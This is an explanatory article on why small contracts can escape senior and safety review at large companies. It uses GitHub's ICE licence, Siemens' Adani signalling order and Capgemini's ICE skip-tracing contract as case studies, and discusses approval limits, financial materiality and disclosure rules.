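# Why small revenue lines can escape board and safety review at large AI companies

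## How a deal gets reviewed, followed through one $200,000 licence

Large companies sign far more contracts than their senior people can read, so they sort them, mostly by value. An internal table of approval limits, also called a delegation of authority, sets out who may sign a contract of a given size. A manager can sign a small one, the chief executive signs a large one, and a handful go to the board of directors. Some companies also run a safety review, which checks whether a product, or a customer's use of it, could cause serious harm. Sorting by value makes sense when the worst a contract can do is lose money. It works less well for software and AI models, because a customer can pay very little for them and use them on a great many people.

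Small deals may therefore escape the people best placed to stop a harmful one, but this is hard to confirm. A deal can also go unexamined because a reseller or a separate subsidiary made the sale, or because the customer's work is secret. Sometimes an executive does examine the deal and approves it. One small deal, a $200,000 licence that GitHub sold to the US immigration agency, left enough records to trace it from the sales desk upwards.

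### The sale

GitHub runs a service where programmers store, share and review code. In April 2016 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose work includes detaining and deporting immigrants, bought a licence for GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of the product that customers install on their own machines. ICE renewed the licence in 2019, the year after Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion. The purchase and the renewal both went through a reseller, so GitHub had no direct contract with ICE. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, described the sale in a message to staff that GitHub published on 9 October 2019. The revenue was less than $200,000, which Friedman called "not financially material for our company". GitHub did no consulting for ICE and, according to Friedman, could not see what the agency was building.

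The product was not an AI system, but the features that made the 2019 sale awkward (a standard product, a middleman and a customer with coercive powers) have little to do with whether the software is intelligent. GitHub has also moved much closer to the centre of an AI company since then. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported that by October 2026 GitHub was about 60% through a move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that its chief operating officer was discussing its place in Microsoft's strategy for AI agents.

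The reseller's name comes from a public-records request. In *Communications related to Github Software and Anacapa Micro Products, Inc*, Rose (2019) asked ICE for its correspondence about a contract with Anacapa for GitHub software, which Rose said was signed on 15 August 2019. ICE asked for clarification. Anacapa was already a large supplier to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Federal Compass, a database of government contracts, lists a 2012 award to the firm under which the department has placed $322.1 million in orders. It is unclear whether the GitHub order went through that contract, but if it did, it made up less than 0.1% of that total.

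Government agencies make purchases of all sizes through resellers. In April 2025, for example, ICE bought Microsoft's enterprise software licences through Dell, in an order that HigherGov, another contracts database, values at up to $18.8 million. The GitHub sale was both small and made through a reseller, and either fact could have kept senior people from noticing it.

### Who has to sign

Companies seldom publish their approval limits, and neither GitHub's nor Microsoft's table for 2019 is public. *Spend Authorization Limits for CFOs and CEOs* has the closest available figures, which finance executives shared anonymously through NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance chiefs. The limits below are based on what one member, at a company with revenue below $5 billion, described. They cover spending, so they only illustrate how limits on sales might work.

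| Value of the commitment | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to $250,000 | Staff below vice president |
| Up to $1 million | Any vice president |
| $1 million to $2 million | A division president, the general counsel or a corporate vice president, plus the corporate controller |
| $2 million to $25 million | The chief executive or the chief financial officer |
| Above $25 million | The board of directors |

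A $200,000 commitment is in the lowest band. It would have to be more than five times as large to need review by anyone above a vice president, and 125 times as large to reach the board's threshold.

Other companies set different limits. At a second member's company, the chief financial officer can approve up to $40 million without the chief executive's signature. At a founder-led company in the same discussion, the chief financial officer's authority stops at $2 million and the chief executive approves everything above it. The executive who described that arrangement to NeuGroup warned that low limits risk "a bottleneck at the top". Approval limits are defensible because if every small contract needed the chief executive, the company would slow down badly, or the chief executive would sign without reading. A $200,000 licence would not have needed the chief executive's approval at any of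 these companies.

The table is also a poorer guide to risk when it covers sales. When a company spends money, it can lose roughly what it spends, so the amount is a fair first guess at the risk. The price of a sale measures what the company stands to gain, so a low price makes the sale look harmless when it only shows that the gain is small.

A company can sort contracts for review by more than their value. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), a professional body for in-house lawyers, offers members a template called *Contract Review and Approval and Signatory Authority Policy*. Under it, who signs a contract depends on the contract's type and duration as well as its amount, and certain contracts need a written risk analysis. The template includes a form for summarising a contract to the board. A second ACC template gives customer sales contracts their own line, near those for lawsuits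 and joint ventures. A purchasing table that carries the name of the Bukhatir Group, a conglomerate in the United Arab Emirates, moves capital spending up one band whatever the sum. (The site may not be official, so the table serves only as an example.) A company could add a line for sensitive customers to a table like these in an afternoon, though agreeing on who counts as sensitive would take longer.

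### Legal, sales and safety checks

Lawyers and sales managers usually review a deal before anyone signs it. In most software companies, they look more closely the further the deal departs from the standard one, such as when a customer wants a large discount, special liability terms or a promise of new features. A sale of the ordinary product on standard terms gets very little review, because standard terms are meant to make close review unnecessary.

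One example is an addendum that GitHub (2015) prepared for federal buyers. It names GitHub's controller, the officer in charge of its accounts, as signatory and is dated 30 September 2015, about seven months before ICE's first purchase. Among other things, it covers how the licence may be transferred and the government's right to release the terms under freedom-of-information law. It is not certain that ICE bought under these terms. Still, once a company has settled terms for every federal agency, the parks service and the deportation service can accept the same document, and the next agency's order raises no new legal question.

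Selling through a reseller weakens the check further, because the reseller handles the customer's paperwork. GitHub had licence terms, and Friedman promised in the GitHub memo to act on any violations it discovered. But the software ran on ICE's own machines, where GitHub would not ordinarily see what happened.

GitHub seems to have known about the deal, even though it went through a reseller. For its article *GitHub is trying to quell employee anger over its ICE contract*, the Los Angeles Times saw screenshots from an internal chat channel in which sales staff appeared to celebrate the renewal. The message congratulated four colleagues on a "$56k upgrade at DHS ICE", with emojis of a siren, a bald eagle and an American flag. Employees who opposed the contract claimed in a fact sheet that the sales team had actively pursued it, and GitHub did not directly answer that claim. On 22 October,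 Chief Operating Officer Erica Brescia told staff which parts of ICE were probably using the product. Based on customer-support conversations, the company believed they included Enforcement and Removal Operations, the division that detains and deports people.

So GitHub's salespeople knew who the customer was, and its support staff had a fair idea which offices used the software. That is a good deal more than the "no visibility" Friedman had described two weeks earlier, although knowing which office used the software didn't tell them which project it was for. The company evidently had enough information to prompt a closer look, but nobody has pointed to a review trigger, a stated condition that would have required a salesperson or support engineer to escalate the sale to someone with more authority.

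A safety review might have supplied one. Microsoft had set up an internal AI ethics committee, Aether, in 2017, but a server for storing code would not obviously have been its business. Friedman's memo and the press coverage do not mention Aether or any similar check at GitHub. Friedman did cite a "policy framework" that GitHub shared with Microsoft. From the description, this was a set of principles that leaders applied once a dispute had reached them, with no evident role in bringing disputes to their attention.

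### What "not financially material" means

Friedman's phrase comes from securities law and accounting, where financial materiality is the test of whether a fact matters enough to investors that a company must disclose it or report it correctly. In the United States, the modern test dates from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a Supreme Court case about what shareholders must be told before they vote on a transaction. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact would be material if a shareholder *might* find it important, because companies would then protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia.

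Some facts are only possibilities. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) a company had publicly denied that it was in merger talks while it was in fact holding them, and shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. For events that may or may not happen, the Court said, materiality depends on a balance between the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company. As a rough formula:

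weight of an uncertain event ≈ probability × magnitude

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ICE licence carried a 1% chance of costing Microsoft $1 billion in lost business and legal trouble. The expected loss would be 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million. That is fifty times what the licence brought in, which might make a sensible salesperson hesitate, but only about 0.03% of Microsoft's net income for 2019. Judges have not set a numerical threshold for the balance, so the example doesn't show how a court would rule. But it does suggest how large the possible loss from a small deal must be before it matters to a company of this size. Magnitude here also means magnitude for the company, so a family's deportation would count only if it led to a lawsuit, a lost customer or a fall in the share price.

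Accountants have a cruder shortcut, the 5% rule of thumb, which treats an error as probably immaterial if it changes a reported figure by less than 5%. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%. Management and the auditor dismiss the errors as immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The SEC staff rejected this reasoning. A percentage may serve as a first step, but relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error can, for instance, turn a loss into a profit, conceal that the company missed analysts' forecasts, qualify managers for a bonus or hide an unlawful transaction.

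The bulletin is staff guidance and lacks the force of a Commission rule, but it has lasted. The law firm Akin Gump expected courts to judge materiality by the facts of each case rather than by percentages. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) covered a meeting at which experts judged that the bulletin had held up well over 25 years.

The ICE licence was tiny by any of these measures. Microsoft reported revenue of $125.8 billion and net income of $39.2 billion for the year to June 2019.

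| Measure | Result for $200,000 |
|---|---|
| Share of Microsoft's revenue | 0.00016%, or about 50 seconds' worth |
| Share of net income, if every dollar were profit | 0.0005% |
| 5% of net income | $1.96 billion |
| Licences of this size needed to reach that 5% | About 9,800 |

Friedman was right that the licence mattered little financially. If anything, the figures overstate its importance, because he gave $200,000 as an upper bound and did not say how many years it covered. He may have meant only GitHub by "our company", and GitHub's separate accounts are not public, but losing the licence would hardly have affected a business worth $7.5 billion either.

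The SEC staff's warning against judging materiality by size alone doesn't quite apply to Friedman's decision. The staff were writing about errors in financial statements, and there is no suggestion that GitHub had misstated anything. In the text printed in the Federal Register (1999), they also said they did not mean to give definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. Their test concerns only investors. Every non-numerical factor on their list bears on how an investor would read the accounts, and when the bulletin came out, the SEC quoted its chief accountant, Lynn Turner, on the need to consider carefully "the impact of an item on investors". The two factors closest to outside harm are compliance with regulation and the concealment of something unlawful, and neither fits an openly acknowledged, lawful sale to a government agency.

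A finding that a deal is immaterial therefore gives no direct information about the people it may hurt. A licence worth 50 seconds of revenue may help an agency detain thousands of people. A bad currency hedge, meanwhile, may be highly material without injuring anyone outside the company. Under US securities law, harm to people becomes material only when it is expensive enough for investors to care, though some other reporting rules define materiality partly by effects on people. Using materiality to decide whether a deal deserves ethical scrutiny therefore answers the wrong question, and the mistake is hard to notice because "material" just means "important" in ordinary English.

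### Disclosure and the board

Public disclosure can act as a late check, since outsiders can object to deals they know about. Two US rules determine most of what outsiders can see of a company's contracts and business lines, and neither made the ICE licence visible.

A listed company files a Form 8-K, normally within four business days, when something important happens. It must report signing a material contract only if the contract falls outside the ordinary course of business, and selling software is a software company's ordinary business. This exemption has exceptions, chiefly for a contract on which the company substantially depends, but it otherwise covers sales of any size. Microsoft's licence to ICE was exempt because it was an ordinary software sale, and a $200 million licence would probably not have needed a notice either.

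The other rule does depend on size. Accounting standards require a company to report separately on any operating segment that reaches 10% of the combined total for revenue, for profit or loss, or for assets. For Microsoft in 2019, the revenue threshold was about $12.6 billion, well above what it had paid for all of GitHub. Microsoft reported three segments that year and included GitHub in one of them, Intelligent Cloud, which had revenue of about $39 billion. A reader of the annual report could not have worked out what GitHub earned, let alone what ICE paid it. Government purchasing records were more useful, but even they listed the contract under the reseller's name.

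The board is the highest level of review. Directors approve a small number of very large deals. Company law also gives them a separate duty to keep themselves informed about serious risks, whatever the price of any one contract. There is no indication in Friedman's memo or the news coverage that the ICE licence went to Microsoft's directors. Under approval limits like those above, it would not have needed their signature. They may have heard about it later as a staff dispute, but no public record shows whether they did.

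### What the leadership did

Friedman wrote that GitHub's leaders learned in August 2019 that a renewal was pending. Other accounts date staff objections to the contract earlier. In a Washington Post report that NDTV carried, an employee said staff had been meeting the leadership since July to oppose it. A former employee told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that people had wanted it cancelled since early 2017, when President Trump's travel ban came in, and that opposition grew after Microsoft announced it would acquire GitHub. Friedman became chief executive only in late 2018, so these statements may all be true, but the company as a whole had known about the contract for at least two years.

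The date of the renewal is uncertain too. Rose said the contract was signed on 15 August, but the Los Angeles Times put the renewal on 4 September. ICE may have signed with the reseller first and GitHub booked the sale later, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, GitHub's leaders may have spent part of their deliberation deciding whether to break a contract that ICE and the reseller had already signed.

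GitHub's leaders discussed the licence for weeks, and Friedman also talked to Microsoft. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) described GitHub as having its own management and some independence from Microsoft. At an internal meeting, a staff member asked Friedman how far that independence went. According to a transcript that Motherboard obtained, Friedman replied that it would have been "very challenging" to take a position very different from Microsoft's, because government customers and policymakers "see us as a single company". He added that this had been a conversation and "not a matter of taking orders purely". In this case, GitHub's link to Microsoft moved its answer closer to Microsoft's existing policy on government customers, although deals can also get lost in a subsidiary.

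GitHub's leaders kept the contract and pledged $500,000 to nonprofits that support immigrants. The pledge was at least two and a half times what the licence had earned, so GitHub lost money overall. Many employees still objected, and more than 150 of about 1,300, including a vice president, signed a protest letter in less than an hour. Microsoft employees also circulated a letter. GitHub's executives cancelled a question session planned for 11 October, blaming leaks. At the end of the month, a staff engineer, Sophie Haskins, resigned because the contract was still in force.

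The chief executive knew about the renewal even though the sum was small. One line in a long memo used the small sum as an argument for renewing, but the argument was weak because it works equally well for the other side: if $200,000 is immaterial, the company can easily give it up. Chef, a much smaller software company in Seattle, had agreed a few weeks earlier not to renew its own contract with ICE, after staff protested and a former employee deleted code in objection.

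The reasons that seem to have mattered more to Friedman would apply to a deal of any size. In February 2019 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had defended a $479 million Pentagon contract on much the same principle, that the company would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. That contract was about 2,400 times as large as the ICE licence. GitHub would probably have made the same decision if ICE had paid ten times as much.

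The case that the deal escaped review because it was small is stronger for the period between the first purchase in 2016 and the summer of 2019. There is no public sign that any senior person reviewed the original sale, and under the usual approval limits nobody senior would have had to. But this is an inference from a lack of public evidence. GitHub's leaders in 2016 may have known about the sale and seen no problem with it, when a different president was in office and the policies that later caused the outcry had not begun.

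### Should a toolmaker ask?

Friedman's main argument was that GitHub sells a tool developers use for their own private work, which is different from consulting, where a company's own employees work on a customer's project. Microsoft has licensed Word for more than three decades without demanding to know what people write with it. Friedman wrote in the GitHub memo that requiring developers to tell their suppliers what they were making would "undermine the fundamental rights of software developers".

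Friedman also argued that immigration policy should be set by officials whom voters choose, not by an unelected company like GitHub. He said a company that dislikes a policy should campaign, sue and donate, as GitHub and Microsoft had done, rather than cut off government customers. He added that cancelling would not change the policy and that ICE also investigates human trafficking and child exploitation. Brescia later went further and argued that poor technology at ICE hurts immigrants through lost case files, missed court notices and wrongful deportations, a view Brescia attributed to nonprofits and refugee advocates. Raices, a Texas nonprofit that gives immigrants legal help, publicly rejected the idea that such groups want ICE to have better technology.

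The employees were blunter in their letter, writing, "We cannot offset human lives with money." They said no donation could make up for the harm ICE was doing "with the help of our labour", and that continuing the deal would make GitHub complicit in human rights abuses, whatever its executives said in public about the policies.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The Word comparison is persuasive against inspecting what customers make, which GitHub could not have done anyway with some 40 million users. But the employees wanted GitHub to stop selling to one named organisation, which it could identify from its sales records without any surveillance. A company can decline to ask what its customers build and still consider who they are. The comparison would also be weaker for most AI models, because customers typically use them on servers run by the maker or its partners,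 and the maker can often see more of that use than GitHub could see of a machine in an ICE office.

Friedman's democratic argument is harder to answer. If every supplier of ordinary tools chose which lawful agencies deserved them, a few companies would hold a veto over elected governments, and people who cheer when ICE loses its software might feel differently when a public health department does. The employees have to answer that a policy can be lawful and still be something a person should refuse to assist. An approval table can't settle that disagreement. A review can make sure that someone with authority considers the disagreement before the contract begins, but with the ICE licence that seems to have happened about three years late.

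Friedman was still defending the sale in June 2020. An engineer, Josh Nichols, asked how the leadership reconciled its support for Black Lives Matter with its business with ICE, according to a Los Angeles Times report reproduced on the Nexa mailing list. Friedman replied that pressing for policy change did more good than turning away a customer who could switch to a competitor such as GitLab. Microsoft's own business with the agency has since grown well beyond one licence. Singh (2026) reported in February that Microsoft had confirmed it supplies ICE with cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools. The company was responding to a Guardian article that said the agency had more than tripled the data it kept on Azure in six months. Microsoft said it did not think ICE was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

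## Siemens and Capgemini: contracts their chief executives said they had not known about

Friedman knew about the ICE licence before GitHub renewed it. But Joe Kaeser of Siemens and Aiman Ezzat of Capgemini said they learned what their companies had agreed to only after the contracts were in force. Siemens had sold railway signals, not AI, but its case is an unusually direct comparison because Kaeser himself blamed the size of the order.

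### The Adani signalling order

On 10 December 2019 Siemens, the German engineering group, signed a contract to supply signalling for the railway to the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland, Australia. The Indian conglomerate Adani was developing the mine, which environmental groups had long opposed. One of those groups, Market Forces, said 61 companies had already publicly declared that they would not work on the mine.

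Kaeser answered thousands of emails from campaigners to Siemens with a form letter, which appears in RenewEconomy's *Siemens boss says he didn’t know about contract with Adani coal*. He wrote that he had not been aware of the matter until very recently, probably because of the "relatively very small number" attached to the signalling business. He added, "But maybe I should have."

Miller (2020), in *Investors criticise Siemens over Adani contract*, put the order at €18 million, or about A$29 million at the time. RenewEconomy gave the group's annual revenue as more than A$134 billion, so the order was about 0.02% of it. It was still about a hundred times as large as GitHub's licence. Under the approval limits that NeuGroup's member described, a commitment of this size would have needed the signature of the chief executive or the chief financial officer. Siemens was far larger than that member's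 company, and the order evidently went ahead without Kaeser. When approval limits rise with revenue, fewer deals reach top executives as a company grows, even though the projects involved, such as this coal mine, are no smaller.

Kaeser spent about a month looking into the order and then kept it. He said in his statement of 12 January 2020, *Joe Kaeser on Adani Carmichael project* (Kaeser, 2020), that he had consulted the Australian government and environmental organisations, and had wanted to hear from the resources minister, Matthew Canavan, in person. Canavan replied on 18 December, eight days after Siemens had signed, that giving in to the protesters would insult Australia's working people.

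Kaeser gave several reasons for keeping the contract. Australian governments and courts had approved the mine, and he said the Wangan and Jagalingou, the Indigenous people of the area, had too. He argued that the mine would go ahead with or without Siemens because competitors had also bid for the signalling. He also saw "practically no legally and economically responsible way to unwind" the contract without neglecting his fiduciary duties (his legal duties to act in the company's interest). Siemens had, however, secured a right to withdraw if Adani broke its environmental obligations. Kaeser wrote that he might have acted differently if Siemens had been his own company.

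The fiduciary argument makes more sense as one about reliability than about money, since a group of this size could have absorbed the loss of an €18 million order. Customers who buy trains and power equipment need to believe that Siemens will deliver even after bad press. But that argument applied only once Siemens had signed. Before 10 December, the company could have turned the order down without breaking a promise, and Kaeser conceded that "we should have been wiser about this project beforehand."

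It is less clear whether the order escaped review altogether. Kaeser's list of reasons includes "an expansive and very detailed due diligence report", but he did not explain who wrote it or when. If Siemens staff wrote it before the signing, somebody did examine the order, and the failure was that nobody told the chief executive about a famous controversy. If the report came afterwards, perhaps nobody examined the order before the signing. Kaeser's letter supports the claim that the order was too small to reach him, but does not establish that it was too small for anyone to check.

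Shareholders criticised the order at their meeting on 5 February. Vera Diehl of the fund manager Union said that if Siemens had examined the environmental and reputational risks carefully, it "would never have signed this order". Winfried Mathes of Deka, which held almost 9 million Siemens shares for German savings banks, called the decision "incomprehensible" and feared massive damage to the company's image. Miller reported that Kaeser told the meeting the deal was "irrelevant" to whether the mine opened. Diehl and Mathes spoke for investors, whom the test of financial materiality protects, and the order mattered to them even though it was worth only 0.02% of revenue.

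### What Siemens changed

Kaeser promised a sustainability committee with outside members, which he called a first in Siemens' history. It would have "the power to stop and escalate projects of critical nature to sustainability", including those in which Siemens was only indirectly involved, as in Queensland. He set no minimum project value for using that power. He offered a seat to the leader of Germany's Fridays for Future movement, who declined and suggested an environmental expert instead. Kaeser rejected the suggestion, saying the world had enough scientists describing the problem and needed leaders to solve it.

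Siemens' later changes reached further down the company. According to its *Sustainability Information 2020*, Siemens reviewed all projects against environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards and was introducing a tool to identify risks in them. Siemens introduced a company-wide tool, the ESG Radar, in its 2021 financial year, according to a company statement quoted by a contributor to *How does the company assess the risks of modern slavery and trafficking*, a page on Wikirate, where volunteers compare companies' disclosures.

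By 2023 Siemens also had a Sustainability Risk Due Diligence Process. According to its *Sustainability Report 2023*, the sustainability department sets minimum standards for the process, which apply to customer business across the group. Siemens was strengthening its controls, primarily in the sales department, and trained salespeople to use them. The report lists coal, oil and gas, mining and occupied territories among the areas of concern, so a salesperson with an order for a railway to a coal mine would recognise it as falling within them.

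Siemens' statement that it reviews "all projects" suggests that even small sales are checked. It is unclear whether small orders get the same thorough check as large ones or only a quick screen. It is also unclear whether the committee ever used its power to stop a project. Siemens' salespeople now have to consider coal, but without an example of an order the company turned down, outsiders can't tell whether this has ever led it to give up a sale.

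### Capgemini's contract to find people

Capgemini is a French consulting and technology group that sells AI, cloud and data services to other organisations. It reported revenue of €22.5 billion for 2025, of which 0.4%, or about €90 million, came from Capgemini Government Solutions, its subsidiary for US federal work (Capgemini, 2026). Le Monde estimated the subsidiary's revenue at about €80 million (Pinaud, 2026, *Capgemini cherche à sauver sa réputation en se débarrassant de sa filiale*).

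In December 2025 ICE awarded the subsidiary a contract for skip tracing, which means finding people whose whereabouts are unknown. According to the contract's public description on HigherGov's *70CDCR26D00000015*, ICE hands over case data, including about 50,000 last known addresses a month. The contractor checks these against commercial data and search engines, both automatically and manually. It can also send people to watch an address, and it collects photographs and documents to show that someone lives or works there.

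Part of the subsidiary's pay depended on how many migrants it located (Petitjean, 2026, *How a top French corporation got involved in helping Trump’s ICE*). ICE had hired ten companies on these terms and aimed to trace as many as 1.5 million immigrants, according to The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025). One of the other companies was supplying "AI agents" that it said could track people autonomously and map their families and associates.

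Bidders almost certainly understood what the addresses were for. Bouzouina (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, reported that ICE had told them in a written answer in November that their findings "may lead to raids".

### The first payment and the ceiling

ICE initially committed $4,816,783 to the subsidiary. The contract ceiling, the most ICE could pay over two years, was $365,821,218, or 76 times as much. Google's first Pentagon AI contract had a similar gap between the first payment and the revenue the company expected.

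The Intercept reported that another company in the ICE programme, BI Incorporated, had received $1.6 million of a possible $121 million. BI is an immigrant-tracking firm owned by the private prison company GEO Group. For both companies, the first sum was about 1.3% of the ceiling. ICE may have set its first orders in proportion to the ceilings, but two companies are too few to be sure.

Whether the Capgemini contract counts as small depends on which of the two figures is entered on the approval form. The table converts euros to dollars at the late January 2026 rate of about $1.19 per euro.

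| Compared with | First order ($4.8 million) | Ceiling ($365.8 million) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's 2025 revenue | 0.018% | 1.4% |
| The subsidiary's 2025 revenue (about $107 million) | 4.5% | 3.4 times |
| The subsidiary's unclassified revenue as a lead contractor over 12 months ($34.6 million) | 14% | 10.6 times |

The $34.6 million in the last row comes from Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work*. The figure leaves out classified contracts and work done as a subcontractor, which may account for much of the difference from the subsidiary's total.

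ICE could divide the work among its ten contractors as it liked and did not owe any of them the full amount, so a finance department should not treat the $365.8 million ceiling as a revenue forecast. But the ceiling is a better number than the first order for deciding who should review the contract, because it shows how far the work can grow without anybody signing a new one. Under the limits in NeuGroup's example, a contract the size of the first order would go to the chief executive or the chief financial officer, and one the size of the ceiling would go to the board. Capgemini's own limits are not public.

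The programme had grown fast before the award. ICE first planned to spend up to $180 million on it, according to procurement records cited in 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants*. Cameron's *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms* reports that ICE soon dropped that cap and guaranteed contractors multimillion-dollar payments. By late December the ten companies could earn more than $1 billion in total.

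If ICE had paid Capgemini's subsidiary the full amount in two equal yearly payments, the subsidiary would have received about $183 million a year and grown to nearly three times its size. Whoever ran its finances must have noticed that possibility. That doesn't show that anyone told head office in Paris, and Ezzat had an unusual defence on that point.

### What a Special Security Agreement blocks

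Ezzat responded to the growing scandal on LinkedIn on 25 January 2026. In the post, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that Capgemini's leaders "were recently made aware, through public sources, of the nature of a contract" that ICE had awarded to the subsidiary. His claim was narrower than some of the headlines it produced. He said he had not known what kind of contract it was, but he could still have known that ICE was a customer.

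He explained that the subsidiary operated under a Special Security Agreement. Many foreign-owned contractors work for the US government under an agreement of this kind, which lets them handle classified material while keeping it from their owners. The agency in charge is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out the usual arrangement:

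1. A US company under foreign ownership or control wants to do classified work. To get clearance, it accepts an agreement that limits what its owner can see and do. The agreement lasts five years.
2. The company has its own board. Three outside directors and one or two of the company's officers sit on it, and all of them have security clearance. The foreign owner gets one or two seats, for representatives without clearance.
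3. The outside directors and the cleared officers form a Government Security Committee, which oversees classified and export-controlled matters. The owner's representatives do not belong to it.
4. The committee decides how much notice the owner's staff must give before a routine business visit. A written plan also governs email, telephone and video calls.
5. The company reports on its compliance every year, and DCSA reviews it.

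Ezzat's description closely matches this. According to Washington Technology, he wrote that independent US directors controlled the subsidiary's board and that "decision making is separate, networks are firewalled". He also wrote that the group had no access to classified contracts or to "anything relating to the technical operations" of the subsidiary.

The arrangement still leaves the owner with more influence than Ezzat's account suggests. DCSA describes the owner's directors as having "a direct voice in the business management of the company". Under a stricter type of agreement, the proxy agreement, the owner surrenders its rights to US citizens whom the government approves and keeps a say only over a few large matters, such as selling the subsidiary or putting it into bankruptcy. Capgemini had the less strict type. Terms vary, and Capgemini's agreement is not public, but under the usual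 terms its representative on the subsidiary's board could have asked which unclassified contracts the subsidiary was bidding for.

Stopping a bid would have been harder, because Capgemini's representatives had one or two votes out of at least five and could have been outvoted. The agreement is therefore a fairly good excuse for failing to prevent the contract, but a much weaker one for not knowing what the contract involved.

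The agreement also gave the decision to people who had little reason to share the group's concerns. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* (FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence) tells outside directors to enforce the agreement and to serve the company's best interests in a way consistent with US national security. A director can do both conscientiously without asking whether a French consulting group should help find people for deportation.

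### What anyone could have read

ICE published its call for tenders for the skip-tracing contract on 31 October 2025, ran an open competition and received 51 bids. Pinaud wrote that anyone who consulted the call could have understood the contract's purpose, since it described services to find people for enforcement and removal operations. On 23 December The Intercept named the subsidiary and reported the $365 million ceiling. Ezzat posted a month later that Capgemini's leaders had learned of the contract "recently" and "through public sources". Both may be accurate, but the information had been public well before they learned of it.

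Petitjean, who writes for the French research group Observatoire des multinationales, traced the subsidiary's contracts with ICE back to at least 2007. Some were worth tens of millions of dollars. According to the French outlet Les Jours, whose findings Bouzouina summarised, the early work included modelling how many people ICE could detain. A former senior ICE official told Les Jours that the agency "would be paralysed" without the company's staff. In the 12 months that Washington Technology examined, ICE supplied about $22.6 million, or 65.3%, of the unclassified revenue the subsidiary earned as a lead contractor. The subsidiary held 13 contracts with the agency, according to Verdict.

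One of the warnings came from the US government in 2021, when the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published an audit of an earlier contract between ICE and the subsidiary. The inspector general found that ICE had overpaid by $769,869 and had not made sure that the contractor's staff had the required skills and experience. The auditors were concerned with wasted money, and most of their criticism was of ICE. But the Capgemini name appeared in the summary, which would have been a natural reason for someone at the Paris headquarters to ask what the subsidiary was doing for ICE.

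Capgemini had advertised the work on a "customer stories" page of its website, which described how its team helped ICE's removal division "minimize the time required and the cost incurred" in deporting people. No security agreement prevented Capgemini's management from reading that page. Capgemini deleted it after Petitjean's group wrote about it.

Petitjean reported that the subsidiary's existing Homeland Security contract was amended on 9 October 2025 to add skip tracing for ICE, for more than $7 million. The amendment came two months before the December contract and was worth more than that contract's first order. Capgemini also said in its defence that the December contract was "not being executed" because of a legal challenge. That may have been true, because although the first order was due to run from 18 December to 15 March, a government can commit money to an order without any work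 taking place. However, Pinaud reported that the subsidiary had been supplying the same kind of service under the October amendment, which weakens this defence.

The security rules may well have hidden how the work was done. Petitjean could not establish which tools the subsidiary would have used to find people, for example, and headquarters in Paris would not have had access to the case files either. But the customer, the purpose, the ceiling and the long history were public. Ezzat ran a group with hundreds of thousands of employees, and quite plausibly had not personally heard about one award to a subsidiary with 0.4% of the revenue. It is much less plausible that nobody at headquarters knew the subsidiary helped ICE deport people.

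### An emergency board meeting and a sale

The story became a crisis when the broadcaster France 2 covered it on 26 January. Capgemini had just announced a reorganisation that could cut 2,400 jobs in France, so relations with the unions were already poor. A union delegate who had worked there for 32 years told AFP he had never seen a crisis like it, according to Black Belt News Network's *Capgemini staff were told a contract with ICE faced a legal challenge*. The finance minister, Roland Lescure, urged the company in parliament "to question the nature of these activities", according to Associated Press' *France’s Capgemini to sell unit that provides tech services to ICE* (2026). Investors, including the asset manager Mirova, asked for explanations, and the shares fell nearly 4% in four days.

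De La Hamaide and Boucey reported for Reuters that the subsidiary's independent board had begun reviewing the contract and that Ezzat had promised a review of its contracting procedures. Without waiting for the results, the 15 members of Capgemini's own board met on Saturday 31 January and Sunday 1 February and decided to sell the subsidiary. Capgemini announced, without mentioning ICE, that US legal restrictions "did not allow the Group to exercise appropriate control over certain aspects" of the subsidiary's operations.

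That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the restrictions were not new. Capgemini had presumably accepted them when the subsidiary took up classified work, and it had collected the profits since. The lack of control became embarrassing only in January.

On 12 September 2026 Capgemini agreed to sell the subsidiary to ITC Federal, a US contractor that works for homeland security and defence agencies. The sale closed on 30 September at an undisclosed price. Capgemini's shares rose 6.4% on the first trading day after the agreement, according to ABC Bourse's *Capgemini bondit de plus de 6% en Bourse* (2026). The subsidiary's earnings were far too small to explain the rise. Investors may have been relieved to see the scandal end, or something else may have lifted the shares.

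According to *ITC Federal Acquires Capgemini Government Solutions* (Edwards, 2026), ITC Federal planned to turn the subsidiary into a new business called ITC Digital Solutions and to expand at the Department of Homeland Security. It is unclear whether the skip-tracing contract survived the legal challenge. Kaeser had argued that refusing the signalling order would not stop the mine, and Friedman had argued that ICE could buy its software elsewhere. Capgemini's exit is some evidence for that view, since ICE kept access to the same supplier under a new owner. It doesn't show that refusal is pointless in general, because Capgemini sold a working business instead of declining to bid.

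### Size or structure

The first payment on each contract was about 0.02% of group revenue. Kaeser said he had not heard of Siemens's contract because it was so small, but Ezzat did not give that reason for Capgemini's. When Capgemini announced the sale of the subsidiary, it said the business made up 0.4% of group revenue, to reassure investors that they would lose little.

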